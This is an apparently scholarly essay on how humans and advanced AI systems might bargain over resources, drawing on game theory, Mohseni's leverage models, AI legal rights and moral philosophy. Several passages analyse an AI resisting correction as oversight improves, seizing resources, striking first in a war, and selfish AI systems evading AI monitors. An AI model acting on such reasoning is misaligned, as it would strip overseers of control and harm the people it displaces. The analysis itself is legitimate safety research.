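Yudkowsky's example assumes that each party knows the other's source code. Researchers study such cases as program games, in which each party submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, and neither party can gain by submitting a different program.

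Being able to read each other's programs helps parties trust each other, but it doesn't determine the split. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a folk theorem for these "program games". Any feasible payoffs can occur in equilibrium if each party gets more than the others could limit it to, even if the parties meet only once. For example, two programs that accept only a 50–50 split can be an equilibrium, as can two that accept only 30–70.

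The programs might not even make compatible demands. DiGiovanni's post *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) considers two advanced AIs, Alice and Bob. Bob could avoid incompatible demands by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own. But Alice could write hers to demand more if Bob looked first, because someone who looks is probably planning to adapt. Bob might therefore prefer not to look. He could also write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible, but Alice could write one that demands more from such programs.

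DiGiovanni argues that two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they find most relevant. So if Bob makes a fair demand, he can't assume that Alice will reason as he does and make one too. DiGiovanni also says we shouldn't assume that advanced AIs will play an equilibrium, since each may have a reason to commit itself before it knows what the other will do, though he doesn't think conflict is inevitable. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that an AI could become very powerful without becoming good at avoiding failed negotiations.

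*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a partial remedy. For example, two AIs could bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail, instead of fighting a real one. Both would be better off whenever talks failed, and they would not need to agree on what is fair. This makes failure less harmful but does not determine the split, so humans who were going to accept 20 units would still get 20.

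### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when AI agents learn different standards of fairness. In one of their games, two agents got something only if they chose the same option. One option gave the larger total, and the other gave more to the agent who was worse off. In another, the agents moved around a grid and collected coins. The researchers trained the agents separately, then paired them.

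Separately trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin game, where there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both had learned the same standard, and much worse when one had learned to maximise the total payoff and the other had learned to also limit inequality. In the bargaining version of the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

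Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch between them when it noticed a disagreement. In the matching game, cooperation failed only if the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepted both standards always ended up following the one its less flexible partner insisted on. Flexibility therefore helped prevent failure, but it also gave the other side a reason to be stubborn.

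These agents were small learned policies, either tables of action probabilities or modest neural networks. They had access to each other's payoffs but could not discuss what would be fair. The experiments show that differences over fairness can prevent cooperation even without hidden information, but they don't show how often this would happen with today's models.

Later results with language models are more mixed. Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinated much better with models from their own family than with models from other families. They also tested a game in which two players at different places on a board decide who gets each of several disks. If the players agree about a disk, its owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value, so any assignment they agree on is an equilibrium.

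The researchers paired two sizes of GPT-oss with choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. With ordinary instructions, both models averaged 28.5 points, but the human players got 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The larger model's results were similar to those of a simple cooperative strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. Both players can see this division from the layout of the board, whereas humans and an AI dividing 100 units of electricity may have no comparable cue.

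## What humans can expect when AI systems need them less

A party has bargaining power only if the other side wants something from it or has something to fear from it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a species for which neither was true. These rational creatures lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could not resist, or even "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly they were provoked. Hume thought that common humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but that people would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and the creatures could have no rights or property. In his view, people have rules of justice because the rules are useful, and a party that can simply take what it wants has no use for them.

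*Hume on Resentment* notes that if creatures were rational but weak, their rationality would still let them obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their low position. Only their weakness would exclude them from the conventions that create rights.

Critics object that under contractarianism, someone who can neither help nor harm the others has nothing to bring to an agreement, and so has no claim on them. The usual examples are infants, people with severe disabilities and animals. Parents might bargain on their children's behalf, but the children would then be safe only as long as someone powerful cared about them. Gauthier's Green People were in this position, and humans could be too if AI systems became capable enough.

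### How much exchange can protect humans

Mohseni models how humans might lose their bargaining position by degrees. Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, here 100 units, and the outcome depends on a handful of quantities:

- Independence is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps if humans stop contributing. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
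- Capability, *k*, is how much the AI could achieve towards its own goal with all the resources and full productivity.
- The cost of conflict for humans is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they would lose if bargaining failed. The AI's cost of conflict is a fraction of the output it could achieve at full productivity.
- Bargaining power is the AI's weight in the asymmetric Nash solution.
- Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff instead of its own goal.

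The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the fraction of the resources that humans get and *s* is how productive those resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive, humans get the same payoff from a third of them, and are better off than before with any more than that.

Suppose the AI cares nothing for humans and its independence is 0.4, meaning it could achieve as much with all 100 units and no human help as with 40 units and full human help. It will therefore give up at most 60 units to keep humans contributing. Humans need more than 33 units to be better off than they would be without the AI, so any human share between 33 and 60 benefits both sides. If the AI's independence rises to 0.8, it will give up at most 20 units, so no share benefits both.

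Humans also need some minimum share, say 5 units, to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. In general, exchange can leave both sides better off only if independence is below 1 minus the larger of two shares, the one that restores the humans' old payoff and the one that keeps them productive. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable achieves a thousand times as much both with and without human help, so it will still give up the same share.

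Even when a mutually beneficial division exists, the two sides may not agree on it, because the humans' disagreement payoff can be lower than their pre-AI payoff. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the example with an independence of 0.4 and shows the humans' payoff under the agreement as a percentage of their pre-AI payoff.

| Humans' loss if bargaining fails | Equal bargaining power | AI's bargaining power 0.85 |
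|---|---|---|
| None | 118% | 106% |
| Half | 99% | 69% |
| 90% | 85% | 41% |

In four of the six cases, humans accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI. If the AI had all the bargaining power, humans in the bottom row would get the 22% they need to stay productive, even if the AI depended on them completely.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off, but the agreement reached with an uncaring AI did so in only 37%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

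Humans have more leverage if they can harm the AI. At an independence of 0.8, the AI would give up 20 units for their help. If humans could also destroy a fifth of what it could produce at full productivity, it would give up as much as 40 units to avoid a breakdown, and they could get the 33 they need. But the AI would be better off if humans did not exist than if it gave up 33 units, so the arrangement depends on deterrence, which requires a credible threat. The threat also weakens if the AI becomes ten times as capable and humans can still destroy only the same amount, because they then threaten 2% of its potential output instead of 20%.

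Mohseni assumes that AI systems need humans less as they become more capable, and that the harm humans can do to them shrinks relative to their output. Neither assumption follows from the model. For example, new tasks for humans might keep appearing, so AI systems might continue to depend on them. Some very unequal partnerships in nature last, such as the one between animal cells and the mitochondria that supply them with energy, but they tend to last only while the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

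### How much an independent AI would have to care

Now suppose the AI no longer needs humans and has nothing to fear from them. Leaving them the fraction *x* that restores their old payoff, *b*, costs the AI *kx* of its own goal. An AI with alignment *a* gives the human payoff a weight of *a* and its own goal a weight of 1 − *a*. It therefore gains by leaving humans that share only if *ab* is greater than (1 − *a*)*kx*, which means that *a* must be greater than

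*kx*/(*kx* + *b*).

A larger share doesn't make this easier, because each additional unit does humans less good and costs the AI just as much.

If AI has made resources ten times as productive for humans, humans need a tenth of the resources, so *x* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.63. The last column gives the alignment humans need if the AI also has all the bargaining power. It is higher because the AI then gives humans resources only until it values the next unit more in its own hands than in theirs.

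| AI's capability, *k* | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The middle column uses only the requirement that both sides be better off together than apart. It doesn't depend on Nash's solution, so choosing different axioms doesn't help humans here. Mohseni also applied three symmetric solutions to part of the parameter range. When independence was above 0.8, the median alignment required was 0.97 under Nash's solution and 0.96 under both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

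An alignment of 0.94 means little by itself, because it depends on how one scales the two payoffs, and neither party's preferences determine the scale. Mohseni's more general claim is that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever fixed units one chooses. This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value it gets from another unit of resources keeps growing relative to what the unit is worth to humans. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible might have such goals, but one that wants to run a single museum well probably doesn't. With insatiable goals, 42% of Mohseni's parameter combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with none when the value of the AI's goal was independent of its capability.

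Growth might also reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy humans. If humans become more productive with resources as fast as the AI becomes more capable, *kx* stays constant. With *k* and *s* both at 100, or both at 1,000, the minimum alignment is only 0.61. But people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is, so the share they need may stop shrinking while the AI's uses for resources keep expanding. And an independent AI that doesn't care about humans at all has no reason to leave them even a very small share if it can use those resources itself.

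The AI must also care about the humans' actual payoff. Suppose its alignment is nominally 0.9, but only half of its concern for humans follows that payoff, and the other half is attached to a constant, such as a satisfaction score that no longer changes. It then bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.82.

Competition between AI systems can erode alignment too. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, those that give humans a third of their resources will lose ground to those that give nothing. To prevent this, the expected penalty for keeping everything has to be at least a third of a system's resources. Catching half of the selfish systems and confiscating half of their resources gives an average penalty of only 25%. If AI systems do the monitoring themselves, detection gets worse as selfish systems spread. For example, if monitors would catch 90% of the first few selfish systems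 and confiscate half of their resources, selfish systems would still take over once they made up more than about 26% of the population.

### Whether an independent AI would leave humans alone

An AI that doesn't need humans may also have no reason to fight them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, humans keep what they had before AI even if bargaining fails. Mohseni accepts this, though the two sides would no longer be partners.

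The argument is much less reassuring if the AI wants the same resources as humans. It could take land or energy by force, or outbid people for them. Farms alone cover about a third of the world's land. An AI that wanted to grow quickly might care most about such resources early on, before it had access to others, which is also when humans would be least able to cope with losing them.

Mohseni considers the case where humans value being able to correct the AI as well as their own consumption. Keeping humans fed and housed could take few resources, but letting them change the AI's goal puts that goal at risk. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it accepts correction only if its alignment is at least *r*/(*r* + *c*). Here *c* is the weight humans put on control, and *r* is the chance that they would use it to correct the AI, multiplied by the value of what the AI stands to lose. With *c*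 at 0.25 and *r* at 0.5, the required alignment is 0.67. If the chance of correction rises from one half to certainty, *r* doubles and the required alignment rises to 0.8. Better oversight therefore gives the AI more reason to resist it, even without insatiable goals.

### Comparative advantage and chokepoints

Many economists would object that trade doesn't require humans to be better than AI at anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less by doing the job. An AI that is better than humans at everything could have the same reason to hire them.

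The lawyer hires help because she is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein show that this difference matters a great deal to humans. Suppose maintaining some servers would take an AI 10 hours of chip time and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a human doing the same job needs 20 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and other necessities. An AI that is short of chips but has plenty of energy will hire the human. An AI that is short of energy will do the job itself, and it has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

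A shortage of chips may also become a shortage of energy. If the AI can build more chips, and each extra hour of chip time takes half a kilowatt-hour, the AI uses 6 kilowatt-hours in total to do the job itself, much less than the human's 20. Mohseni points out that the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that humans could keep well-paid jobs alongside superior AI, allows for this exception.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a good wage. It means that human work adds something to what the AI can produce alone, so the AI's independence is below 1. To be as well off as before AI, humans have to add more than the share they need. If the AI's independence is 0.95, they add the equivalent of at most 5 units, so they would be poorer than before if they needed 10.

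Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the humans' share up to the value of their help, but again no further. The AI systems may not compete if they are copies of one model or if one developer runs them.

When humans compete with each other, however, they can lose everything they would have gained, as with the two towns that could each supply a site for a power station. Mohseni shows that when identical groups can all supply an input, they get only their disagreement payoffs, however much the AI depends on that input. Only a supplier or coalition that controls a chokepoint, something the AI can't get elsewhere, can get what its cooperation is worth.

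In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and supply chains that the AI needs. This elite stays above its pre-AI payoff without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the elite's bargaining power and cost of conflict, they would need no alignment when independence is 0.5. Government control of chips could therefore preserve human leverage over AI while leaving most people's welfare dependent on how the people in control treated them.

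### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want the law to create more reasons to trade. Today an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable AI has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, even though both would be better off if neither did.

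A contract not to attack couldn't be enforced after a successful attack, because no one would be left to sue. It is also hard for humans to credibly promise not to switch an AI off, since they could withdraw the promise later. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might, for example, offer a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. It needs property rights to keep what it earns, and protection from harm so that its partners can't extort better terms. Each trade is small enough for courts to enforce, and a long series of trades can be worth more to both sides than one victory. In their model, neither war nor peace without trade can produce more than 6,000 units of value in total, while peaceful trade produces 10,000. Rights also make it possible to deter an AI with fines, which it would have no reason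 to fear if it expected to lose everything anyway.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every human right. They think that giving the systems rights to copy or improve themselves without oversight could quickly upset the balance of power, and that a right to privacy would make it harder for humans to estimate what the systems can do.

Even with these rights, mutual attack is an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked does best to attack first. The law can help both sides expect peace, much as a focal point does. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the two sides in a human conflict usually remain able to help or hurt each other.

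The proposal is meant to prevent war and doesn't settle how the parties divide the gains. Courts could enforce an agreement that gave humans 41% of their former payoff just as well as one that gave them 118%. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights will do little for human safety once human labour has no value to AI systems. Trade in land and other resources could continue, but only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted.

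The economist Robin Hanson's proposal, which Mohseni discusses, relies less on human labour. In 2009 Hanson argued that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. This could work well even if nobody wanted to hire a human, as long as the AI systems kept respecting human property.

AI systems might still respect human property because they would need property law for dealing with each other, and confiscating human property could make their own less secure. I think this is the best argument for the proposal, but it is weaker if AI systems can easily tell human owners from AI owners and confiscate only from humans. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once humans couldn't. If another AI enforced it, humans would depend on that AI caring about them. If each AI had a built-in commitment to obey the law,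 that commitment would itself be a form of alignment.

Barnett supports legal freedom for AI systems partly because it could reduce their incentive to deceive. An AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to escape or hide its intentions than one under strict control, which may have a great deal to gain from both. This is a good reason to grant such freedoms while humans still have something of value to offer, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what the AI would do once it had everything it needed.

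### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Bargaining may also break down before AI systems become independent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a model that political scientists developed for wars between states to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose humans and an AI are in conflict over 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy 20 units. War is then worth 40 units to each side on average, so both prefer any division that gives each between 40 and 60 units to fighting.

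That range disappears if both sides are too optimistic. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from a war, and no division of the 100 units can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Multiple-choice test scores don't show how an AI would do in a war, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides may also bluff or interpret the same evidence differently, and many people may find it hard to believe that an AI could be an opponent at all.

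Agreeing about the odds of winning a war would not be enough to prevent one if those odds were about to change. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to divide now and another 100 next year. A war now would destroy 20 units in each year and give the winner the other 160. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 112 units to them. By next year their chance will have fallen to 10%. Fighting would then be worth only 8 units to them, so the AI could offer them just 8. Even if the AI gave humans all 100 units this year, they would end up with 108, less than the 112 they could expect from fighting now.

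Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which humans get everything this year and 20 units next year. Humans would have 120 units in total and the AI 80, compared with the 48 the AI could expect from a war. But next year the AI would have no reason to give humans more than 8 units. Because of this commitment problem, a declining party may fight, or a rising party may strike first because it expects an attack, even though both know that a better deal exists.

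Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability would be particularly dangerous, since gradual changes leave more room to renegotiate. Some agreements would also shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would strengthen its bargaining position, while having it accept an off-switch would weaken it. This makes it harder to split the difference on self-improvement or off-switches than on electricity.

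If fighting started, it might be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians or stop at a border because both sides recognise the same limits. An AI may have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities between the two sides, such as by separating military from civilian AI systems or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Other suggestions include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, more trade and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions.

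Mohseni examines a milder form of the commitment problem, in which humans can halt the development of more capable AI instead of going to war. In one example, capability is about to rise from 2 to 100. If the AI is unaligned, humans halt development in 65% of the possible future situations even though both sides could have gained by continuing. At an alignment of 0.8, they do so in 86%, because the moderately aligned AI already gives humans all the resources in the first period, and humans therefore have more to lose by letting it become independent. These halts disappear only when alignment passes about 0.995.

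A binding promise about future shares would prevent these losses at any level of alignment. But it would have to bind an AI that might later be able to outwit whoever enforced it, and the two sides would still have to bargain over its terms. Humans would get better terms if they bargained while the AI still needed them or while they could still stop its development. Goldstein leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humans, because strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is that much stronger, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

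## Whether moral reasoning without prior values leads to impartiality

An AI that no longer needed humans and had nothing to fear from them would leave them a fair share only if it cared about them or about fairness. Developers can try to build in that concern, but a long tradition in philosophy holds that reasoning can produce it. On this view, anyone, whatever they wanted at the start, will find that other people's interests count if they think clearly enough about what to do. If so, a far more capable AI might also be fairer.

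An argument that moral reasoning without prior values leads to impartiality has to persuade an agent that starts out caring about nobody else. It also has to show how much others' interests count, because an AI that gave them a little weight could still take 79 of 100 units.

### Universal laws and the value of humanity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant proposed testing an action by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. The agent must be able to will that everyone act on the same maxim. Applied to a strong AI, the argument goes like this:

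1. A rational agent acts on a maxim that it takes to justify its action.
2. What justifies an action for one rational agent justifies it for any other in the same circumstances.
3. So an agent may act only on maxims that it could will everyone to follow.
4. No agent could will that the strong always take whatever they can, because it might one day be weak itself.
5. So a strong AI may not take whatever it can.

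The fourth premise is doubtful for an AI that has good reason to think it will never be weak. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when he imagined someone so independent that he would rather endure any hardship than accept help. An AI could also choose a convenient maxim, such as dividing the surplus in proportion to computing power. Everyone could follow this maxim, even if it left humans with 1% of the surplus.

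Kantians reply that no finite agent can rule out needing others, and that the maxim must be the one the agent really acts on. An AI that would drop its maxim if humans had more computing power isn't really acting on it. This test rules out insincere maxims, but an AI that would sincerely accept 1% in the humans' place still passes.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) relies less on guesses about what an agent might need later. Her argument starts from what it takes to value anything:

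1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so it needs reasons.
2. It finds them in descriptions under which it values itself, such as parent or scientist.
3. It could give up any of these descriptions, but not its need for reasons, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.
4. So an agent that values anything must value its own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so one agent's reasons can be reasons for another.
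6. So the agent must value humanity wherever it occurs.

Critics have mostly attacked the fifth premise. Two chess players, for example, can understand each other's reasons for a move perfectly well without adopting them. Korsgaard answers that we can't hear "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" as mere noise, and that once we understand the question, we feel the other person's claim on us. This describes most people well, but it doesn't show that a listener who understood the question and felt no claim would be making a mistake.

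David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if every agent must value its humanity, something could decline to be an agent in Korsgaard's sense. It might choose effective plans without asking whether its aims deserve endorsement. Korsgaard's defenders say that we can't opt out of being agents, because anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already reflecting like one. This reply may not apply to AI systems, because a developer might be able to build one that never asks that question.

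### Rights from the conditions of action

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to show that an agent who denies other people's rights contradicts itself:

1. An agent acts for purposes that it regards as good.
2. It could not pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So it must regard its freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So it must hold that others ought not to take them away, which means that it claims a right to them.
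5. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
6. The same ground applies to every other agent, so it must accept that they have the same right.

The argument doesn't require the agent to start with any concern for others, but its fourth step has a problem. A goalkeeper has to stop the ball, but needn't think that the other team ought not to shoot. An AI could likewise protect its power supply against humans as it would against storms, without claiming a right to it. Bernard Williams made an objection of this kind in 1985. If the agent claims no right, the argument shows only that each agent has reason to protect its own freedom.

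Deryck Beyleveld, who defended the argument in a 1991 book, thinks an agent can't regard something as necessary for all its purposes and also accept that others may take it. But "others may take it" can mean either that the agent is willing to let them or that they would violate no duty by doing so. The AI can strongly oppose losing its power supply and still think that humans would violate no duty by cutting it off.

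Even if the argument works, it does little to determine a fair division. If humans need 20 units of electricity to live and act, Gewirth's principle would forbid leaving them with 10. The rights he defends go beyond survival to things like education, which help people pursue more of their purposes, but they don't provide a formula for splitting a surplus, so a 50–50 split and a 30–70 split might both be consistent with them.

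### Reasons that do not depend on desires

Derek Parfit thought that Kantians and Humeans alike looked for reasons in the wrong place. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind what happens on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, but they seem irrational. Parfit later developed a general theory of such reasons in *On What Matters* (2011), and the route from there to concern for others is roughly this:

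1. What agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it on Tuesday, whether or not he wants to.
2. What makes agony bad doesn't depend on whose agony it is.
3. So every agent has some reason to prevent anyone's agony.
4. A fully rational agent that knows the facts responds to its reasons.
5. So a fully rational AI would give some weight to what happens to humans.

The opposing view goes back to Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Practical reasoning can show an agent how to reach its aims or that two of them conflict. But to adopt a new final aim, one it pursues for its own sake, the agent would need a standard by which the new aim was better. If it already has that standard, the reasoning started from a value, and if it doesn't, the standard gives it no motive. The philosopher Steve Petersen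 raises the same difficulty about AI systems in *Machines learning values* (2020), where he notes that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further background standard. Sharon Street argues that a coherent version of Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be very strange but not mistaken.

A good reply to Humeans starts with reasons for belief. Most Humeans accept that we have reason to believe what the evidence supports, and a fossil is evidence about the past whatever anyone wants. If reasons for belief can be independent of desire, it is unclear why reasons for action can't be. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that we already act on such reasons. Someone who isn't hungry buys food today because she will be hungry tomorrow, and her desire to shop comes from seeing that she has a reason to do so.

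This makes Parfit's view respectable, but it doesn't show that more capable systems will respond to moral reasons. Training and competition would tend to eliminate an AI that ignored evidence, because it would fail at almost anything it tried to do. They might not eliminate one that ignored human suffering, since it could still achieve its goals.

Parfit also didn't think reason requires strict impartiality. He thought that when one act would make things go better overall and another would be better for us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. An AI that took 60 units instead of 50 might therefore be fully rational by his standard too.

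### Choosing without knowing who one is

Another approach gets impartiality from ignorance. People who had to choose a division without knowing which party they were would have a selfish reason to consider every position. John Harsanyi used this idea in the 1950s, and Rawls made it central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called it the veil of ignorance. Both imagine rational people looking after themselves without knowing who they are, yet the two theories can recommend opposite divisions. Suppose there is one human and one AI, and that the numbers measure how well off each would be on a shared scale:

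| Division | Human | AI | Average | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being either party and maximises expected utility, so the chooser picks B. Rawls's parties have no basis for assigning probabilities. They are also choosing once, for life, and some of the possible outcomes would be intolerable. He therefore thinks they should make the worst position as good as possible, which favours A. (Rawls compares positions by their share of basic goods such as income and liberties, not by utility.)

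Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who always followed Rawls's rule could never fly to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash. Following the rule would also mean choosing A over a division that gave the human 49 and the AI 10,000. Rawls never meant the rule for everyday decisions, and he thought the special conditions behind the veil justified it. But he chose those conditions, including the lack of probabilities. Theorists of rational choice disagree about whether someone in complete ignorance should assign equal probabilities to the possible outcomes or not assign probabilities.

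The two theories can also lead to the same choice. If the table showed units of electricity, and each party's utility were the logarithm of its units, average utility would be 3.91 under A and 3.80 under B. Harsanyi's chooser would then pick A as well.

Harsanyi claimed to derive utilitarianism from impartiality and rational choice. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, finds that these premises support adding up utilities but don't fix the weights or the scales. The derivation needs everyone to rank lives the same way, including lives as different as a human's with 20 units and an AI's with 100. Suppose division A gives a human and an AI 50 units each, while division B gives the human 20 and the AI 100. A human observer who thinks a unit does an AI half as much good as it does a human prefers A, which averages 37.5 to B's 35. An AI observer that counts units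 equally prefers B. Both observers are impartial, and both assume an equal chance of being either party. If observers instead assign their own probabilities, as Mongin considers, they can also end up giving different people different weights.

The result also depends on which AI copies the chooser might turn out to be. Suppose there are many humans and many AIs, and the table shows what each individual gets. B has the higher average as long as humans make up less than 62.5% of the possible identities. With three humans for every AI, B averages 40, which is lower than A's average, but with 99 AI copies for every human, B averages 99.2. Someone who starts more AI copies can therefore change which division an impartial chooser would prefer.

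Applying Rawls's rule requires identifying the worst-off, though not counting individuals. A stored copy that nobody runs gets nothing under either division, so if the chooser could turn out to be one, the worst outcome would be the same under A and B, and the rule would rank them equally. A self-interested chooser would also have no stake in the outcome if they turned out to be a system without experiences. Excluding such systems may be correct, but it requires a judgment about moral status that the veil of ignorance can't provide.

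### Why a strong party would accept the veil

An AI that knows it is the AI can see that A would leave it 50 units worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agreement among imaginary choosers gives real people a reason to comply only to the extent that those people can share the choosers' reasons. The AI doesn't share the worry of the choosers behind the veil that they might turn out to be human.

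The encyclopedia therefore separates Rawls and Harsanyi from contractarians such as Gauthier, whose parties can't use moral judgments. Rawls and Harsanyi build ethical values into the choice by asking which principles meet moral demands, such as treating everyone as free and equal. People who already want to be impartial can use their veil of ignorance to work out what impartiality requires. Thoma tried to avoid assuming a desire to be impartial, and Binmore explains our use of the veil as a product of evolution. But an AI in a strong bargaining position could accept either account and still insist on 100 units.

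Real uncertainty about its future position might persuade an AI to agree to a fixed share. Suppose it expects 80 units if it stays on top and 20 if a rival overtakes it, but could agree now to a permanent 50. If it is risk-neutral, it gains from the agreement only when the chance of being overtaken is above one half. The rival would also have to honour the agreement. Such an agreement is a form of insurance, and the terms the AI would accept depend on how secure its position is.

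### Superrationality

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a form of reasoning he called superrationality. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma reason identically, they will make the same choice. Each should therefore compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperate because mutual cooperation is better for both. This reasoning requires neither a veil of ignorance nor concern for anyone else.

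Playing dove can be the better choice even if the players aren't identical. In Binmore's version of the dilemma, two doves get 2 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. Suppose each player's choice matches the other's with probability *p*. A player who treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 2*p* from playing dove and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) from playing hawk, so dove is better when *p* is above 3/4.

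Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 acquaintances, chosen partly for their interest in such puzzles, and they didn't reason alike. Each made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, and played it against all the others. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. If all of them had cooperated, they would have got $57 each.

Many decision theorists reject the argument for superrationality because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Binmore makes this objection when he calls the argument a symmetry fallacy. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent should consider only what its act causes or also what the act is evidence for, so not everyone accepts superrationality as part of rationality.

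The argument from superrationality is most convincing for two copies of one program that must each demand a share of 100 units in identical situations. Whatever one demands, the other demands too, so the best they can do is ask for 50 each. A human and an AI are in different situations. Even if they reasoned identically, they might both follow the rule "the stronger party asks for 80 and the weaker for 20", and their demands would still add up to 100. To prefer a rule that gives both 50, the AI would have to care what happens to whoever is in the weaker position, which superrationality doesn't require. Copies with the same goal don't have this problem, since each gains when the other does.

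### Whether a more intelligent AI would revise its goals

In 2012 Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee fairness. It doesn't follow that an AI will be selfish, since an AI devoted to equal division is as possible as one devoted to making paperclips.

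Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill at achieving given goals. But the AI that people worry about losing control of has general intelligence, like a human's but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligent system couldn't do the same. They also cite the observation that formal decision theory allows an agent to update its utilities as it updates its beliefs. However, being able to revise its goals doesn't determine which goals an agent will adopt, and it could equally well give up fairness in favor of making paperclips.

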